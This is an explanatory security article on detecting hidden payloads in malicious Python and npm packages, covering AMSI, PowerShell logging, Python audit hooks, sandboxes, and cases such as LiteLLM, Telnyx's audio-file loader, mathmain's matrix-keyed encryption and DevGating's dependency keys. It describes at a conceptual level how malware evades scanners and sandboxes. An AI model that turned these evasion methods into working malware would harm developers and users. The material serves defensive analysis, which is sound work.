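When one script contains another, PowerShell submits each to AMSI when its turn to run comes. But if a loader undoes several layers of encoding before running the result, PowerShell submits the loader and the final script, but not the strings in between.

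Microsoft Office monitors macros, the small programs inside documents, by keeping a running record of their calls to Windows and other components, including the data passed to them. When a macro makes a call that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office pauses the macro and sends the record to the antivirus software. If the software finds it malicious, Office closes the session. The record can show the actual web address or command that the macro used, however the macro put it together. But Office keeps the record in a buffer of limited size, so the oldest entries may be gone by the time of the scan, and a macro that makes no high-risk call doesn't trigger a scan.

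The larger gap is in the languages AMSI covers. Microsoft lists PowerShell, VBScript, JScript (Microsoft's older version of JavaScript), recent versions of .NET and several Office languages. It says AMSI does not support Python or Perl, and it doesn't list Node.js, which runs most npm packages. So AMSI would not have received LiteLLM's decoded Python scripts. Any program can call AMSI, so a developer could make a Python application submit code for scanning. But malware running in another Python process would bypass that check.

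AMSI also can't make antivirus software recognize a new payload. It only gives the software readable text to judge.

### PowerShell script block logging

PowerShell can also log the code it runs. It processes code in units called script blocks, and when script block logging is on, it records the content of each one in the Windows event log as event 4104. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) presented the logging improvements in PowerShell 5 as a way to find out, after a break-in, whether the attacker had run any dynamic code and, if so, what it was.

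For an encoded script that displays "hello", the log would contain the outer script with its unreadable string, followed by the decoded command `Write-Host "hello"`. But PowerShell logs code as received, so if the decoded command is `Write-Host ("hel" + "lo")`, the log shows "hel" and "lo" separately rather than "hello".

This is often enough for an investigator. In its account of a script with six layers, the company GuidePoint Security recommends these logs for finding malicious PowerShell. It says most scripts it encounters have only one or two layers.

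According to Microsoft, an administrator has to turn the logging on, and it then applies only to new PowerShell sessions. The log can capture passwords that a script uses, which would help an attacker who later breaks into the machine. Microsoft therefore recommends Protected Event Logging, which encrypts log entries with a public key. The private key needed to read them stays on another machine.

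TrustedSec, another security company, points out that PowerShell 7 and the older Windows PowerShell 5.1 write to separate logs. An investigator who searches only one could miss part of an attack that used both. Logging also doesn't block anything, so the payload may have finished running by the time someone reads it.

### Python audit hooks

Python has had its own way to capture decoded code since version 3.8. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, the formal proposal for the feature, describes audit hooks. A hook is a function that Python calls whenever certain events happen, passing it the event's name and details. Four of the events are especially useful for finding hidden payloads:

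| Event | When it happens | What the hook receives |
|---|---|---|
| `compile` | Python turns source code into instructions it can run | The source code and file name, if there is one |
| `exec` | A program explicitly runs compiled code | The compiled code |
| `pickle.find_class` | Python looks up a function or class while loading a saved object | The names of the module and the function or class |
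| `urllib.Request` | A program requests a web address through Python's standard library | The address and any data sent |

The command `sys.addaudithook(print)` adds a hook that displays every event. If a program then runs `exec(b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik="))`, the details of the `compile` event include `print("hello")`. The hook displays this code without having to detect or decode the Base64 itself.

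A hook can also raise an error to stop the operation, or end the whole program. Dower considers detection more important than early prevention, because blocking tends to push attackers towards methods that are harder to detect. *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (2019), slides from a talk by Dower and Christian Heimes, gives "log it" as the correct response to an event.

A hook written in Python is easy to add but slow, and it covers only the interpreter that added it. A hook written in C is faster and harder to bypass but requires a custom version of Python.

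This difference would have mattered in the LiteLLM attack. Python ran the malicious .pth file from LiteLLM 1.82.8 before the first line of the user's program, so a hook in that program would have started too late. The hook also wouldn't have covered the new Python processes that the loader started. A C hook can start before Python reads any .pth files, and a custom build of Python applies it to every process that uses that build.

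Dower had anticipated this kind of interference. He rejected a plan to put the hooks in a separate module because one line in a .pth file could have replaced the module and suppressed every event.

Hooks have other gaps. The innermost layers of the eight npm packages JFrog described were compiled Python, which has no source text for a `compile` event to pass on. An `exec` event could still provide the compiled code, but someone would have to decompile it. If a payload starts a program written in another language, Python's hooks can't monitor that program. The `compile` event also happens during ordinary imports, so anyone using it has to filter out a lot of harmless code.

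Audit hooks also don't make it safe to run an unknown package. A comment on Python's bug tracker calls this approach "whack a mole", because an attacker can exploit any operation that nobody thought to add an event for.

### The sandbox that flagged LiteLLM

Defenders can run a suspicious package in a sandbox and watch what it does. The Package Analysis project from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, does this with packages from public registries, recording the files they open, the addresses they contact and the commands they execute. If the payload runs, encoding doesn't hide this behavior.

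OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages and software vulnerabilities, covers the March attack. Package Analysis identified version 1.82.8 as malicious because it executed one or more commands "associated with malicious behavior". The entry doesn't specify the commands, but LiteLLM's loader started a Python process to decode and run a string, which might have been enough to trigger the detection.

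The result doesn't mention version 1.82.7, probably because that version's payload ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. A sandbox that installed both versions without loading the proxy would have triggered only 1.82.8's payload.

The finding, which GCVE's entry also lists, has a timestamp of 11:15 UTC on 24 March, 23 minutes after the attackers uploaded 1.82.8 and, by PyPI's figures, 43 minutes before the first user report. But the database didn't import the result until 09:50 on 26 March, nearly two days after the quarantine, so its entry couldn't have warned anyone in time.

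If PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM at 11:15, the malicious versions would have been available for 36 minutes instead of 152. At a steady download rate, that would have prevented about three-quarters of the 119,000 downloads. But acting automatically on every sandbox alarm would also block some harmless packages.

### When the package contains enough to decode the payload

If a package's loader decodes the payload using only what is in the package, anyone with the package can recover the payload. If the loader also needs something from outside, the package alone isn't enough.

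| What hides the payload | Can a tool recover it from the package alone? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding or compression, with no key | Yes, by undoing each step | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
| Encryption, with the key in the package | Yes, by following the program to find and use the key | ethereim |
| Encryption, with the key elsewhere | No | mathmain |
| The encoded or encrypted data is elsewhere | No | Telnyx |

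A decoder may still fail in the first two cases, but that is a weakness of the tool, since all the information it needs is there. Encryption with the key in the package is the harder of the two. A tool that only looks for encoded strings will find data that looks like noise, and language models almost never recovered encrypted addresses even when given the key.

In the last two cases, even a better decoder cannot supply the missing part. An analyst has to find or guess the key, or get the missing data from wherever the attackers keep it.

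### Telnyx and the sound file

The campaign that hit LiteLLM in March also hit Telnyx, a communications company whose Python package connects programs to its service. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers published malicious versions of the package, 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, on 27 March. The malicious code ran when a program imported the package.

Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* describes how the package downloaded a sound file from the attackers' server, with one file for Windows and another for Linux. On Linux, the loader took the audio data, decoded it from Base64 and used the first eight bytes as an XOR key for the rest. It then passed the result to Python. (Datadog's description puts a key in every 16 bytes of audio, but the code it published matches Akamai's account.)

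The encryption offered almost no protection because the key was in the same file as the data. However, the package did not include the sound file. Anyone who downloaded the sound file while the attackers kept it online could decode the payload. A reviewer who had only the package could see the download address and the decoding steps, but not the resulting code.

The Linux payload stole passwords and other sensitive files. On Windows, the download led to a program with a further layer, a picture whose pixels stored the code of a backdoor. According to Akamai, the backdoor could read files, start programs and give the attackers control of a command line.

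After the upload, PyPI received the first report within 1 hour and 45 minutes and quarantined the project within 3 hours and 42 minutes. The quarantine was automatic. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people it trusts, and enough of these reports can block a project before an administrator acts. The quarantine still took over an hour longer than LiteLLM's.

### mathmain and the secret matrix

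The npm package mathmain contained encrypted code but not the password. SafeDep's *Why Does an npm Math Library Need an Encrypted Loader?* (2026) explains that mathmain is a copy of mathjs, a popular mathematics library, with a loader added to a function that solves systems of equations.

The function calculates the correct answer and then passes a matrix from the calculation to a routine that looks like a type check, which tests what kind of value it has received. The routine turns the matrix into text and uses that text as a password to decrypt a file name and then the payload. The payload is decrypted and runs only if the matrix is the right one, because any other matrix produces the wrong password.

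Scrypt derives a key from the password, and AES-GCM, a form of AES that can detect a wrong key, uses that key for decryption. Scrypt is deliberately slow, so guessing the password takes a lot of computation. How well this protects the payload still depends on the matrix.

For example, suppose an analyst knows that the secret matrix is three by three, with ones on the diagonal, zeros above it and three unknown whole numbers from −100 to 100 below it. That leaves 201³, or about 8.1 million, possible passwords. One processor testing ten per second could try them all in just over nine days. A ten-by-ten matrix of the same kind has 45 unknown numbers and more than 10¹⁰³ possibilities, far too many to try.

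SafeDep's first attempts to find the password failed, but it eventually decrypted the payload, a remote access program. The program took commands through a public chat service and a blockchain network, then downloaded more encrypted code and ran it, so even the decrypted payload didn't contain everything the attackers could run.

Hacktron describes a similar npm package that stores a hash of the correct input and decrypts its payload only if the caller's input matches. The hash lets the program check the caller's input without storing the correct one. But the hash may also help an analyst, who can test guesses against it much faster than by running scrypt on each guess.

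### Eight packages that use other packages as keys

An ordinary part of a developer's setup can also serve as a key. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Island calls DevGating. It began on 25 September 2026 and has involved eight packages in four waves.

The latest wave combines two packages from different PyPI accounts. One, mailreader, contains a working tool for reading emails and a file disguised as its configuration. The file is a pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code when a program loads it. The second package, confext, contains the code that loads the pickle. A scanner that checks each package separately finds a harmless-looking request to read settings in mailreader and a tool in confext that loads whatever file another package gives it.

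The payload in the pickle is encrypted. The malware derives the key from the name of a module in requests, a popular package for downloading web pages. Even with requests installed, the malware can decrypt the payload only if the running program loaded that module before loading mailreader, as many real applications would.

When the key is available, the malware decrypts the payload and creates a .pth file, which stays active even if the user removes the package. It then fetches more code from a public storage site, where the attackers can change it at any time.

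Unlike mathmain's password, this key is public, so an analyst who suspects the method can try the names of modules in popular packages, a small enough set for a computer to test. To get the later code, the analyst needs access to the storage site while the code is still there.

### Why a sandbox can miss these payloads

A sandbox observes only the code it runs. If it imports only mailreader, the requests module isn't loaded, so the malware can't form the key and nothing malicious happens. A defender could defeat this condition by loading requests and other common packages first. But the attackers have already used at least two modules as keys, and they could choose one that fewer programs load.

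Testing every combination of packages would be impractical. PyPI gets about 700 to 800 new projects a day. Testing each with 1,000 popular packages, one at a time, would take at least 700,000 runs a day. Loading many packages together would reduce the number of runs but still wouldn't cover pairs such as mailreader and confext unless the tester knew to combine them.

A general test would be unlikely to trigger mathmain. A sandbox could call the equation solver thousands of times and get the right answer each time without producing the secret matrix. In the Telnyx case, importing the package alone would start the loader. A sandbox without internet access couldn't download the sound file, but it could still record the attempt.

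Some malware runs only when a program calls a particular function, and needs no unusual input. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package whose loader ran when a program called `set()`, the function for storing an item. The security company Checkmarx, which analysed the package, connects this choice with a recent change to npm. Since version 12, npm no longer runs installation scripts automatically, which gives attackers a reason to put loaders in a library's ordinary code.

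A sandbox that only installed indexed-btree would find nothing. A sandbox that called `set()` would also need internet access, because the loader retrieved encrypted pieces of the next stage from a blockchain. The malware finally deleted its files and removed the trigger from the installed package, so a later inspection of the computer could also miss it. Checkmarx recommends monitoring packages as they run, as well as checking them at installation.

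Monitoring on a developer's own machine has an advantage here because the conditions the attackers were waiting for occur there. An audit hook in a program that had already loaded the `requests` library could report confext's attempt to unpickle mailreader's file, and it could capture the decrypted code if the malware passed it to Python as text. But by then the malware would be running on a computer with real passwords.

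### What static review can still flag

A reviewer can notice that a package is preparing to run hidden code without having the payload. Telnyx's package downloaded a sound file and ran part of it as Python code, which no communications library needs to do. In mathmain, a type check decrypted a file and loaded it, and the solver never used the result. Both loaders would have been suspicious even if the attackers' servers were offline and nobody knew the password.

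Comparing a package with its source can also help. SafeDep found that mathmain's loader was missing from the project's GitHub code. Hacktron reproduces Amazon Inspector's finding that the loader in another npm package with encrypted files was missing from the source map, a file that links each part of the finished program to the code it came from. This suggested that someone had added the loader after the normal build. The package also contained a 1.15 MB Base64 file that decoded to encrypted data. Decoding it didn't reveal the payload but did show that the file contained no ordinary JavaScript.

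When packages work in pairs, a reviewer has to examine dependencies together. Mailreader's configuration file is a good place to start, because ordinary settings can use a text format that can't run code. A scanner can identify a pickle and list the functions it would call without loading it. If one of those functions runs code or decrypts data, the reviewer can reject the package without finding the key.
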